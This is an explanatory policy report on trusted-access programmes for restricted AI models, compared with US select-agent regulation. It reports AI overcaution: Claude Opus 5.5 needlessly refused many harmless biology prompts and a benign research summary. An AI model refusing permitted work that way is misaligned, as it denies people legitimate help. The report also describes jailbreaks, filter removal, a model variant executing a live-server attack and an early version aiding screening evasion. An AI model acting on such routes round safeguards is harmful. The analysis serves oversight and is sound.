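# Can trusted access to powerful AI models withstand government scrutiny?

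## What trusted access is and what a government needs to know about it

Trusted access is an arrangement in which an AI developer gives vetted users a model, or some functions of a model, that other people cannot use. R&D World, a trade magazine for researchers, dates the spread of the practice to April 2026, when leading developers began to restrict their most powerful models to vetted users. Most trusted-access programmes concern computer security or biology, where knowledge used to prevent harm can often also be used to cause it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, run the main programmes.

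Under trusted access, a private company judges a capability too dangerous for the general public, then gives it to hundreds of organisations, or thousands of people, based on its own checks. Officials have to decide whether to let this continue, but they depend largely on the company for the evidence.

### How a developer restricts a hosted model

Trusted access depends on where the model runs. A model is a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has a copy can run it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their restricted models. Customers send requests over the internet to servers that run the model and return its answers, so the developer can attach conditions to every exchange.

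The most basic condition for access is an account. Before a company can build software on OpenAI's restricted security models, OpenAI must approve the organisation. The company's administrator then turns on access for a specific project, enables the specific model, and creates a new key, a code that the company's software sends with each request. According to OpenAI's support pages, earlier approval does not extend to the most sensitive level, which needs a separate decision.

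Developers also run classifiers, separate automated filters that read requests or answers and block or flag any they classify as dangerous. OpenAI's filters can stop a request, slow it down or send it to a different model. Developers also train the model itself to refuse some requests. To serve vetted professionals, a developer can switch off filters for certain accounts or offer a permissive variant, a version of the model trained or configured to refuse fewer requests in a sensitive field.

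The difference between the two is large, at least for the most dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often several models completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining exploits together or getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them. For approved users who had the system-level filters removed, the same model completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a permissive variant built on it, completed 95.0%. In one published example, a request for a tool that gets past the password store on Apple computers and decrypts a browser's cookies, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Removing the filters changed almost nothing here because the model still refused, so the decision that matters most is who gets the variant. (The test is OpenAI's own, and it counts whether the model answered, not whether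 the answer worked.)

Finally, the developer can cut a user off by disabling an account, a key or a whole model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control and the others. Anyone can then copy the weights, run the model on their own machines with no account or outside filter, and train it further to weaken its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Published models are common. R&D World counted releases from Google, Alibaba and the Chinese company DeepSeek within about three weeks in April 2026. Trusted access is therefore possible only for hosted models whose weights stay secret, since a thief who copied the weights would also escape the controls.

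### The main programmes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) defines the programme as "an identity and trust-based framework" for putting such capabilities in the right hands. In April the company began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the highest tiers a permissive variant called GPT-5.4-Cyber. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models with fewer filters, and Daybreak Red gives them the permissive variants. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published in September, gives the most recent figures of thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces.

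Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in early April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), which also reported that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations. The total dates from June and covers only Glasswing. Anthropic also said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it intended to expand its Cyber Verification Program so that many more organisations could use Mythos-class models for specific defensive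 tasks. The current model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is open to vetted security teams and, through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, to biologists.

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's restricted family of models for the life sciences. It began on 16 April 2026 as a preview for qualified US companies, and eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since 11 September. Academic laboratories at US universities gained a separate route in October. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute among the customers but does not say how many there are. Like Daybreak, the programme has two levels, Discovery for everyday scientific work and Research for what OpenAI calls frontier biology. The newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, is available only to a limited set of organisations approved for the Research level.

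Trusted access programmes differ in what they withhold. Anthropic kept the whole of Mythos Preview from the public, and in June it conceded that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. It therefore relies on vetting in place of safeguards that do not exist yet. In April, OpenAI considered its existing safeguards good enough for broad release of its general model and restricted only the variant that refuses fewer requests. It uses vetting to decide who may work without those safeguards.

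### Why developers vet users instead of refusing everyone

The developers' case for trusted access begins with the fact that defenders and attackers can send the same request. OpenAI's example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer might send before repairing the code and an attacker who has obtained it might send before breaking in. A filter that reads only the words has to allow both requests or block both. Blocking both hinders legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Vetting adds information that the request does not contain, such as who the person is and which systems they have permission to test. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that the risk depends on the user and the level of access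 as well as on the model.

The other part of the case is timing. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards. OpenAI also expects the capability to spread beyond a few American laboratories, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the period before that happens a "defender's window". If these forecasts are right, refusing everyone access would waste the time defenders have to find and repair flaws before attackers get comparable tools.

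Reasonable evidence suggests that defenders use the time. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. In a separate effort on open-source software, reviewers assessed 1,752 suspected flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real. Six independent security firms did most of the reviewing. Only 62.4%, though still more than a thousand, were as serious as the model had rated them.

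This evidence supports giving defenders the model, but it has little bearing on whether the vetting keeps attackers out or how many users should have access. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* noted that Anthropic was admitting about 40 organisations while OpenAI was preparing for thousands of individuals. Fouad Matin, a security researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Admitting more users reaches more of the small utilities and volunteer programmers who need help, but it also creates more chances for an impostor, a careless employee or a stolen password to defeat the scheme. The gap between the companies has since narrowed, and Anthropic now expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need access to the most advanced tools. A regulator satisfied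 with a programme of 50 well-known companies would have to reassess it at that size.

### Two meanings of "survive scrutiny"

Withstanding government scrutiny can mean that the government lets a trusted access programme continue, or that the programme's claims prove true when somebody checks them. Either can happen without the other. The programme might claim, for example, that approved users are who they say they are, or that the company would notice if one of them turned to crime.

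A government may halt a programme whose controls work well, whether out of caution or for reasons of foreign policy. In June 2026 the US government suspended all access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, through an export-control directive. The suspension alone does not show that Anthropic's vetting had failed. A government may also leave a programme alone without having examined it. Under a presidential order of the same month, developers may voluntarily give the government a model up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. Officials can use that time to test how well the model hacks, but testing it will not tell them whether the developer's customers are honest or whether anyone keeps proper records of what those customers do.

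Permission to continue therefore gives the person running a programme only weak evidence that its controls work. An official who has to defend that permission after an incident will need evidence that the controls themselves work.

### Five questions for a regulator

To check a programme's claims, a regulator needs to be able to answer five questions. Similar questions arise for laboratories that hold select agents, the dangerous pathogens and toxins that US law restricts to registered laboratories and approved people.

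1. Who has access?
2. What did they do with it?
3. Would anyone notice misuse?
4. Can the developer stop access in time?
5. Who outside the company has checked?

A count of approved organisations does not fully show who has access to a model. With GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI approves the organisation, and the customer's administrators then choose which individuals may use the model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* warns those administrators that a user can still have a permission they switched off in one role if another role grants it. OpenAI began placing its security models inside other firms' products with *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), and by September its partners were announcing more than 35 such products and services. Anthropic announced similar plans in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).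 A person who uses one of these products may benefit from a restricted model without appearing on the developer's list of users. OpenAI rules this out for GPT-Rosalind, which approved organisations may use only for internal work, so its users are considerably easier to identify.

Establishing what users did requires records, but some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers. OpenAI warned in April that access to permissive models might come with limits on such arrangements, and that it may know less about who is using a model and why when requests arrive through another company's platform. According to its support pages, however, approval for GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier permissive variant, does not change a customer's existing retention terms. A customer could therefore use a permissive model while the developer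 keeps no record of the exchanges.

The developers' argument for vetting also implies that misuse is hard to notice. If a filter cannot tell an attacker's request from a defender's, an analyst who reads the request afterwards faces much the same problem, although the analyst can look for patterns across many requests. Greater trust can also bring lighter monitoring. OpenAI monitors GPT-Rosalind's Discovery users more strictly than its Research users, who have the stronger models. This is reasonable because Research organisations have passed a further review, but it makes that review more important, since an organisation admitted by mistake gets both a more capable model and lighter monitoring.

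Hosting helps most when access has to be stopped, which OpenAI has already had to do. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, it removed the affected individuals from Daybreak Blue and invited some of them to apply again. This showed that OpenAI can cut off access, but also that a flawed check had been letting people in. OpenAI's notice omits how many people were affected and how long they had access. The delay before anybody notices a problem matters most, because cutting off users does not take back what they have already obtained. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found over 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, each of which could help an intruder gain greater control of a machine. Someone who had obtained a list like that would not need the model again until the flaws were repaired.

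Outside checks exist, but they mostly examine the model. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) reports that the company gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. The security firms that reviewed Mythos Preview's findings checked whether the flaws were real. Both checks provide assurance, meaning evidence that lets an outsider rely on something without taking the operator's word for it. Neither would show whether a user OpenAI approved in April still works for the employer that vouched for them.

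## How the United States controls access to dangerous pathogens

A US laboratory that works with select agents such as anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus must show the government who has access to them, what those people do with them and how the lab guards against loss. Three sets of federal regulations govern select agents: 42 CFR part 73 for those that threaten people, 9 CFR part 121 for those that threaten animals and 7 CFR part 331 for those that threaten plants. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) describes the three as virtually identical in structure and requirements. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service jointly enforce the regulations as the Federal Select Agent Program.

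### Why Congress created the regime

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris bought three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to researchers. Harris, an Ohio man, had trained in microbiology and had links to Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. No law prevented him from owning the bacteria, but the supplier required customers to run an established laboratory. Harris faxed false information on a forged letterhead, giving his home address, and the supplier approved his account and shipped the vials. Its staff became suspicious only when he telephoned to complain about the delay and described the experiments he planned. Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

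The supplier was in a similar position to an AI developer today. It set its own rule for accepting customers, relied on documents the customer provided, and discovered its mistake because an employee was paying attention.

Congress responded in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which told the health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. From April 1997, laboratories that shipped or received a listed agent had to register with CDC, but laboratories that simply kept an agent they already had did not. After letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five in 2001, the FBI asked CDC for a list of every laboratory holding the bacterium. Morse, a CDC scientist who had co-chaired the committee behind the 1996 framework, writes that the list was probably incomplete because laboratories could hold the bacterium without registering.

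Congress then extended the controls to possession and to individual people. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred several categories of people from holding select agents. It also made possessing any biological agent without a peaceful justification a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. A 2002 law required laboratories to register the possession and use of select agents as well as their transfer.

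### Registering a laboratory

A laboratory may not possess, use or transfer a select agent without a certificate of registration. The current rules for human pathogens are in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), part of the government's continuously updated online regulations. Each certificate covers one physical location and specific agents and activities, and lasts at most three years. The application describes the work and lists the rooms, the agents and everyone who will have access. Officials inspect the site before issuing the certificate.

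The latest annual report from the Federal Select Agent Program (2025) shows that 230 organisations were registered at the end of 2024. Just over a third were academic institutions, and 29% belonged to state or local government. Registration can take years. Officials were considering 15 new applications in 2024, including two from 2019. They approved one of those two that year, and the other applicant withdrew.

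A registered laboratory also needs permission before it changes anything on its certificate, including the research. Officials reviewed and approved 960 amendments in 2024, and 551 of them changed the description of a line of work. The government therefore has a fairly current account of what each laboratory is trying to do, which a single approval at the start would not provide.

Every laboratory must appoint a responsible official, who has authority to act for the organisation and must ensure that it complies. The official must be physically at the site, since the regulations rule out supervision by telephone or video, and must have every registered space inspected at least once a year. If the official leaves, the laboratory may keep working with its agents only if it appoints a government-approved replacement. Laboratories can name alternates in advance.

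### Checking the people

Everyone who will have access to an agent must first pass an FBI background check called a security risk assessment. The eCFR defines access as possession of an agent or "the ability to gain possession", so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even if they never open it.

The FBI searches electronic records for grounds that Congress set in law. As enacted in 2001, these cover:

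- people under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- fugitives from justice
- unlawful users of controlled drugs
- foreigners in the country unlawfully
- people whom a court or similar body has found mentally incompetent (the statute's term is "mental defective") or committed to a mental institution
- nationals of countries that the State Department has designated as supporters of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents
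- people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces

Officials may also refuse someone whom a law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of committing a terrorist crime, being knowingly involved with a violent organisation, or working for a foreign power. A private company could not do this part of the check because it does not have the agencies' files.

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. During the year the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people after the FBI identified them as legally barred. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully and six had criminal convictions. Four people appealed, all without success. Refusals made up roughly 0.4% of decisions, and their annual number has stayed between 10 and 30 since 2015. The rate may be low because the check discourages unsuitable people from applying, or because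 few people who have already found work in such a laboratory are unsuitable.

A records check also does little to identify someone with a clean record who later becomes dangerous. The Justice Department concluded that the anthrax spores mailed in 2001 came from a federal laboratory, and that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with authorised access to them, had sent the letters. According to Morse, the laboratory finding was important in shaping stricter rules for Tier 1 agents, those with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and mass harm. Tier 1 includes anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola, and 119 of the 230 registered organisations are registered for at least one Tier 1 agent.

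For Tier 1 work, the employer must itself assess a person's suitability before granting access and continue to monitor them. Staff must report incidents or conditions that could affect their own or a colleague's ability to work safely or protect the material, and attend a yearly briefing on insider threats. Under the regulations, each laboratory writes its own procedures for judging suitability, so standards may vary. Anyone with unescorted access to smallpox must also pass a government check for a Top Secret clearance.

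### Securing and tracking the material

Each laboratory writes a security plan based on the risks at its own site, reviews it every year and tests it with a drill. Laboratories must lock the freezers, escort unapproved cleaners and repair staff wherever they could reach an agent, and forbid people to share keycards or passwords. When someone's role changes, the laboratory must change that person's access to information and equipment. A laboratory may substitute other measures if they give equal or better protection.

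Tier 1 laboratories need at least three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm. They must also confirm that guards or police can arrive within 15 minutes, or build barriers strong enough to delay an intruder until help arrives.

Laboratories must record where each select agent in long-term storage came from, where it is, who took it out, who put it back and what they used it for. They must also keep a separate log of everyone who enters an area containing select agents, with the date, the time and the name of any escort. They must keep these records for three years, in a system that lets others verify their authenticity, and must explain any discrepancy in writing. They must audit the relevant stock in full when a lead scientist arrives or leaves, when a collection moves, or after a theft or loss.

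The inventory works better for toxins than for living organisms. Laboratories record the quantity of each toxin, often in milligrams, and subtract what each person uses. For bacteria and viruses they count containers, but because organisms multiply, someone could grow a new culture from a tiny sample without changing the number of vials.

Moving an agent requires advance permission. The recipient must be registered for that agent, and the authorisation expires after 30 days, or immediately if the facts it was based on change. The recipient must confirm arrival within two business days and immediately report a package more than 48 hours late. In 2024 the programme approved 231 transfers, and laboratories completed 188.

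Small quantities of some toxins fall outside most of these rules. A scientist may hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin, for example, without registering. Anyone who transfers such a quantity must still record the recipient's identity and legitimate need for it, and must report suspicious activity to CDC. This lighter tier resembles what AI developers do now, since the supplier vets recipients and the government can ask to see the records afterwards.

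### Reporting, inspection and penalties

A laboratory that discovers a theft or loss must immediately tell the programme and the relevant law-enforcement agencies, even if it has already recovered the material. It must submit a written report within seven days. The same deadlines apply to a release, in which an agent escapes its primary containment or exposes a worker.

In 2024 the programme received nine reports of losses and none of theft. One laboratory recovered the missing material, and the other eight reports were due to record-keeping errors, such as failing to update the inventory after using or destroying a vial. Morse cites a similar finding by Henkel and colleagues, whose analysis of 727 reports from 2004 to 2010 found no thefts and one confirmed loss, which occurred during shipping, among 3,412 transfers. These figures are encouraging, but if someone takes a sample without changing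 the inventory count, the laboratory has nothing to report. Reporting also depends on laboratories knowing what they have, and an Army laboratory once shipped live anthrax for years believing it was dead.

Releases are much more common, with 273 reports in 2024. Unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample, submitted 190 of them. After the releases, 945 people received medical monitoring or treatment, and nobody became ill. Of those people, 876 were from unregistered laboratories.

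Officials may inspect a site without warning and copy any relevant record. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024, or about 85 for every 100 registered organisations. They tell the laboratory about serious problems immediately and aim to send the full report within 30 business days. They met that target for 88% of the 164 final reports they issued in 2025 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

Penalties rise with the seriousness of the breach. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* grades findings from low risk to those that let officials halt some or all work immediately. A laboratory with systemic problems can agree to a corrective action plan. Officials can also suspend or revoke its registration, refer it to investigators who can impose fines, or notify the FBI of a possible crime. After a suspension or revocation, the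 laboratory must immediately stop all use of the agents, secure them and follow disposal instructions. It has 30 days to appeal to the health secretary, and a revocation stays in force during the appeal.

The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024. It referred one laboratory to investigators over its inventory and records, and reported 14 security matters to the FBI, including the nine losses. The programme takes the small number of problems as evidence that most laboratories comply. That is plausible given how often inspectors visit, but the figures would look the same if officials preferred correcting problems to punishing laboratories for them.

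### What the rules have cost research

The best-known attempt to measure the rules' burden on research is a study by Dias and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010. They compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002 by counting scientific papers, leaving out those the rules would not affect (such as review articles), and dividing the totals by the research funding recorded in two databases. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent.

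The number of papers went up after 2002, but funding went up faster. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* quoted Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, as saying that the price of research had risen by "maybe a factor of 5 for anthrax" and about 2 for Ebola. The underlying figures, which Morse also gives, are these:

| Research papers per $1 million of funding | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
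|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost per paper also rose for the unregulated bacterium. If the same general trend affected all three, the increase beyond that trend was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA PATRIOT Act*, a university announcement, presented the result as a two- to fivefold rise in the cost of select-agent research, without adjusting for that trend.

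Even the smaller figures do not isolate the effect of the rules. The anthrax attacks, the new laws and a surge in biodefence money all came within a short period, and *Klebsiella* research went through nothing comparable. Morse objects that the study did not account for the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal experiments under high containment. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse worked for one of the agencies that enforce the rules, but the objections are sound. A million dollars spent on testing a vaccine in monkeys will produce fewer papers than a million spent on bacteria in dishes, regardless of the rules.

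The study's other findings were mixed. After 2002, more institutions took part and new scientists entered the field, though many did not stay. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. In interviews, researchers told Dias and colleagues that the rules had made collaboration slower and more tedious, especially with foreign laboratories, but had not ended their partnerships.

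Surveys suggest that researchers find the rules burdensome but still support regulation. In 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select-agent researchers reported paying for security upgrades out of research funds. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents rated the FBI check the most effective part of the system. Many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers. The 2010 executive order that created Tier 1, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also cited concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate work.

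Later work has not produced a better estimate of what the select-agent rules cost. A 2012 paper, *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, notes that government agencies have added stricter programmes of their own, which makes it harder to attribute a cost to the select-agent rules alone. *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies* (2018) draws on consultations with researchers, safety staff and diagnostic laboratories to identify the kinds of data that an estimate would need. Participation has meanwhile fallen from more than 400 registered facilities and 13,171 approved people at the end of 2012 to 230 facilities and 8,902 people in 2024. Cost may have driven some laboratories out, but the three that withdrew in 2024 told officials that they no longer needed the agents.

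### What the regime misses

The regime applies to a list of organisms and toxins that officials must review at least every two years. For the revision published in the Federal Register in December 2024, they considered factors such as how easily an agent spreads, whether treatments exist and how easily someone could produce or genetically alter it. The revision took effect in January 2025. Three species of *Brucella*, the agents most often registered with CDC in 2024, are no longer on the list, so the 2024 totals may overstate the regime's current size. Nipah virus is now in Tier 1.

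A list of regulated pathogens gives laboratories certainty about what is covered, but officials have to anticipate each danger. They added laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses only in November 2021. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 law paper, also notes that the rules on synthetic genetic material cover whole genomes but leave out shorter sequences of concern. Reviewing a list every two years would be slow for AI, since OpenAI went through at least three model variants with looser limits on hacking in 2026 alone.

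The list also covers organisms but not the means of working with them, such as laboratory equipment. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, an October 2026 report from Congress's audit office, called for action on the biosecurity risks that arise when agencies dispose of federal laboratory equipment, which they can donate or sell.

The other large gap is that officials inspect only the laboratories they know about. Most select agents exist in nature, where the regulations exempt them. Morse agrees with the microbiologists Casadevall and Relman that a person with some training could isolate many of these agents, and that the rules may therefore give a false sense of security. The rules are most useful for agents that are hard to find in the wild, above all smallpox.

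An unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, escaped notice until December 2022, when a city code-enforcement officer saw a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty and found the laboratory inside. When officials searched the building in 2023, they found about a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of pathogens, including HIV and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Neither is a select agent, and CDC reported finding no select agents at the site. A House committee's report, *Investigation into the Reedley Biolab* (2023), criticised CDC for refusing to test samples and described a freezer labelled "Ebola".

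The operators did not have to register with the programme if CDC was right that the site held no select agents. Even if the "Ebola" label was accurate and they did have to register, inspectors had no reason to visit a laboratory that had never done so. Years earlier, the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* had suggested that Congress might require a survey of existing high-containment facilities, from which officials would at least have learned more about who was operating them.

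Strict control of a hosted AI model doesn't stop people from running a comparable model on their own machines if anyone can download its weights, just as securing a laboratory's anthrax samples doesn't stop people from collecting the bacterium from soil.

### What carries over to a hosted model

A hosted model is easier to supervise than a pathogen in some important ways. A model can't be inventoried like vials of a pathogen, but its developer can record every request and answer, while a laboratory's entry log shows only that someone was in the room. The developer can also withdraw access within moments, whereas a laboratory that loses its registration still has the pathogen.

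The main practical obstacle is the number of customers to inspect. OpenAI alone has approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces for its security models, nearly nine times the number of registered laboratories. Inspecting these customers as often as the government inspects laboratories would take about 1,700 visits a year. A regulator would probably have to inspect the developer closely and check only a sample of its customers.

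| Select-agent control | Does it carry over? | What changes for a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Registration for a named place, agent and purpose | Mostly | The developer can approve an organisation for a particular model and purpose, but a physical location means little |
| Responsible official | Yes | A customer can appoint someone to answer for its users, although that person need not be on site |
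| FBI check on each person | Only with government help | A developer cannot search police and intelligence files itself |
| Continuing suitability checks | Partly | The employer knows the person, and the developer sees only how they use the model |
| Inventory | No | Copying a model's weights or answers leaves the original in place, so there is nothing to find missing |
| Entry and use records | Yes, and they can be fuller | The developer can record each exchange, unless the contract forbids it to keep them |
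| Approval of transfers | Partly | The developer can forbid shared accounts and resale, but cannot stop a user from passing on an answer |
| Reporting of theft, loss and release | Yes, with new definitions | Reportable events could include stolen passwords, wrongly approved users and copied weights |
| Unannounced inspection | Yes | Inspectors need access to records and working systems more than to buildings |
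| Suspension and revocation | Yes, and they work faster | The developer can disable an account, a key or the whole model remotely |
| A fixed list of what is dangerous | Poorly | New models arrive too quickly for a two-year review, so the rules would need to rely on tests of what each model can do |

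## Deciding which models and functions to restrict

Before vetting anyone, a developer has to decide what to withhold. It can restrict a whole model, only a permissive variant, or only certain kinds of request. Each option relies on a different control, so a regulator can also tell from the choice what to test first.

### Whole models, variants and kinds of request

Restricting a whole model is the easiest option to defend. People outside the approved group cannot use it at all, so its safety does not depend on filters recognising dangerous requests or on the model resisting jailbreaks (requests worded or arranged to get around its safeguards). Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in this way because it had no safeguards it considered strong enough. The restriction also denies everyone else a useful tool, since a model that can break into software is usually also good at writing it.

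A developer that restricts only a permissive variant leaves the general model open to everyone and vets only the people whose work the general model often refuses. This shuts out far fewer users than restricting the general model would. But the public model has much of the same ability, held back by refusals and filters, so anyone with a reliable jailbreak has little need of the variant. A regulator should therefore examine the safeguards on the public model first, even though the variant looks more dangerous.

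Filtering certain subjects for everyone except approved users is more precise. For example, *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity group SecureBio, uses 542 biology test prompts written by experts and sorted into three tiers. SecureBio thinks developers should restrict a narrow set of the highest-risk topics, open potentially risky research topics to verified researchers, and let everyone ask about harmless or borderline biology.

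Real filters follow such lines only roughly. On 29 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused nearly all the hazardous prompts but answered only 37.3% of the harmless and borderline ones. A week later it answered 56.7% of them, and its refusals of hazardous prompts had barely changed, so many of the earlier refusals had evidently been unnecessary. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher's blog post, reports that Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to summarise research on a technique for removing human cells from patient samples, while every other model tested wrote a report.

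Developers also need to know what each layer of protection does on its own, because approved users often get a model with one layer removed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model under several safeguard settings. With the external biology filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading screening, although earlier models had refused them. Testing only the public product would have missed this problem, because the fully protected versions refused every time. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request even with the filters off.

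### One software flaw at three levels of access

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, gives a worked example of restriction by access level. It uses a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw and advice on fixing it were already public. OpenAI put two linked requests to its models, each at two levels of access.

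The first request was for a working demonstration of an attack, with instructions. When an ordinary user of GPT-5.5 made this request, either a filter stopped the conversation and pointed the user to the trusted access programme, or the model declined and offered defensive help, such as a check for affected software. An approved user of the same model received the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on.

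The second request was to run the attack against a live server. GPT-5.5 declined even for the approved user and instead offered a plan for checking the user's own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the permissive variant, carried out the attack and reported taking over a test machine.

| Access level | Demonstrate the attack | Run it on a live server |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, ordinary user | Blocked, or defensive help only | Not shown |
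| GPT-5.5, approved user | Provided | Defensive help only |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Not shown | Provided |

The boundary between the upper levels is sensible, since a demonstration on one's own test server harms nobody, while an attack on a stranger's server is a crime. But the second request contained only an internet address, with no evidence that the user had permission to test the machine. At the highest level, OpenAI was relying on its checks of the user and on monitoring to make up for this missing evidence.

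OpenAI also wrote that it did not intend the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. It trained the variant mainly "to be more permissive on security-related tasks" and recommended the general model for most defensive work. The two might therefore score about the same on a test of hacking ability, even though only GPT-5.5-Cyber would attack a live server on request. Officials who restrict models by ability alone would have no reason to treat them differently.

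### Three ways to set a threshold

The simplest kind of threshold is a list. A list of activities lasts longer than a list of named models, which quickly goes out of date. In May, OpenAI's safeguards still blocked approved users of GPT-5.5 from activities such as stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. Users can understand a list like this, and an inspector can test each item. It works less well when the same activity can be innocent or criminal, as with the live server.

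Restricting models based on their measured capabilities avoids having to predict every dangerous use. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. It records how far the model gets with each flaw, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice, which can give the attacker control of the target. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

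An official could set the threshold at a full exploit or a completed attack, but whether a model reached it would depend on the test conditions. AISI's testers limit how much text a model may process in each attempt, and a model might get further with a higher limit. The simulated network also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-run bank.

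The problem is different in biology, where a threshold set at expert level would no longer separate the most dangerous model from those that are merely good. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model beat every human expert score on the group's tests of specialist knowledge. SecureBio has since reported that leading models generally exceed its expert baselines.

The remaining approach is to measure added harm, meaning how much more damage someone could do with the model than with what they can already get. This comes closest to what a regulator wants to know, but it is expensive to measure and the answer changes quickly. In a 2025 laboratory study by Active Site, AI models did not give novices the expected boost. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong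 advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so a decision to leave a model unrestricted based on the 2025 result would already need to be reconsidered.

In practice, lists work for deciding which kinds of request to restrict, and capability tests work for deciding which new models to restrict. Estimates of added harm are most useful for deciding when an existing restriction is no longer worthwhile.

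### The classified benchmark

The US government selects AI models for coverage by measuring their capability, and it keeps the test secret. Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), told several agencies to build a classified process for assessing how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The agencies may share assessments with developers "as appropriate". The test covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous solely for its knowledge of biology would not qualify.

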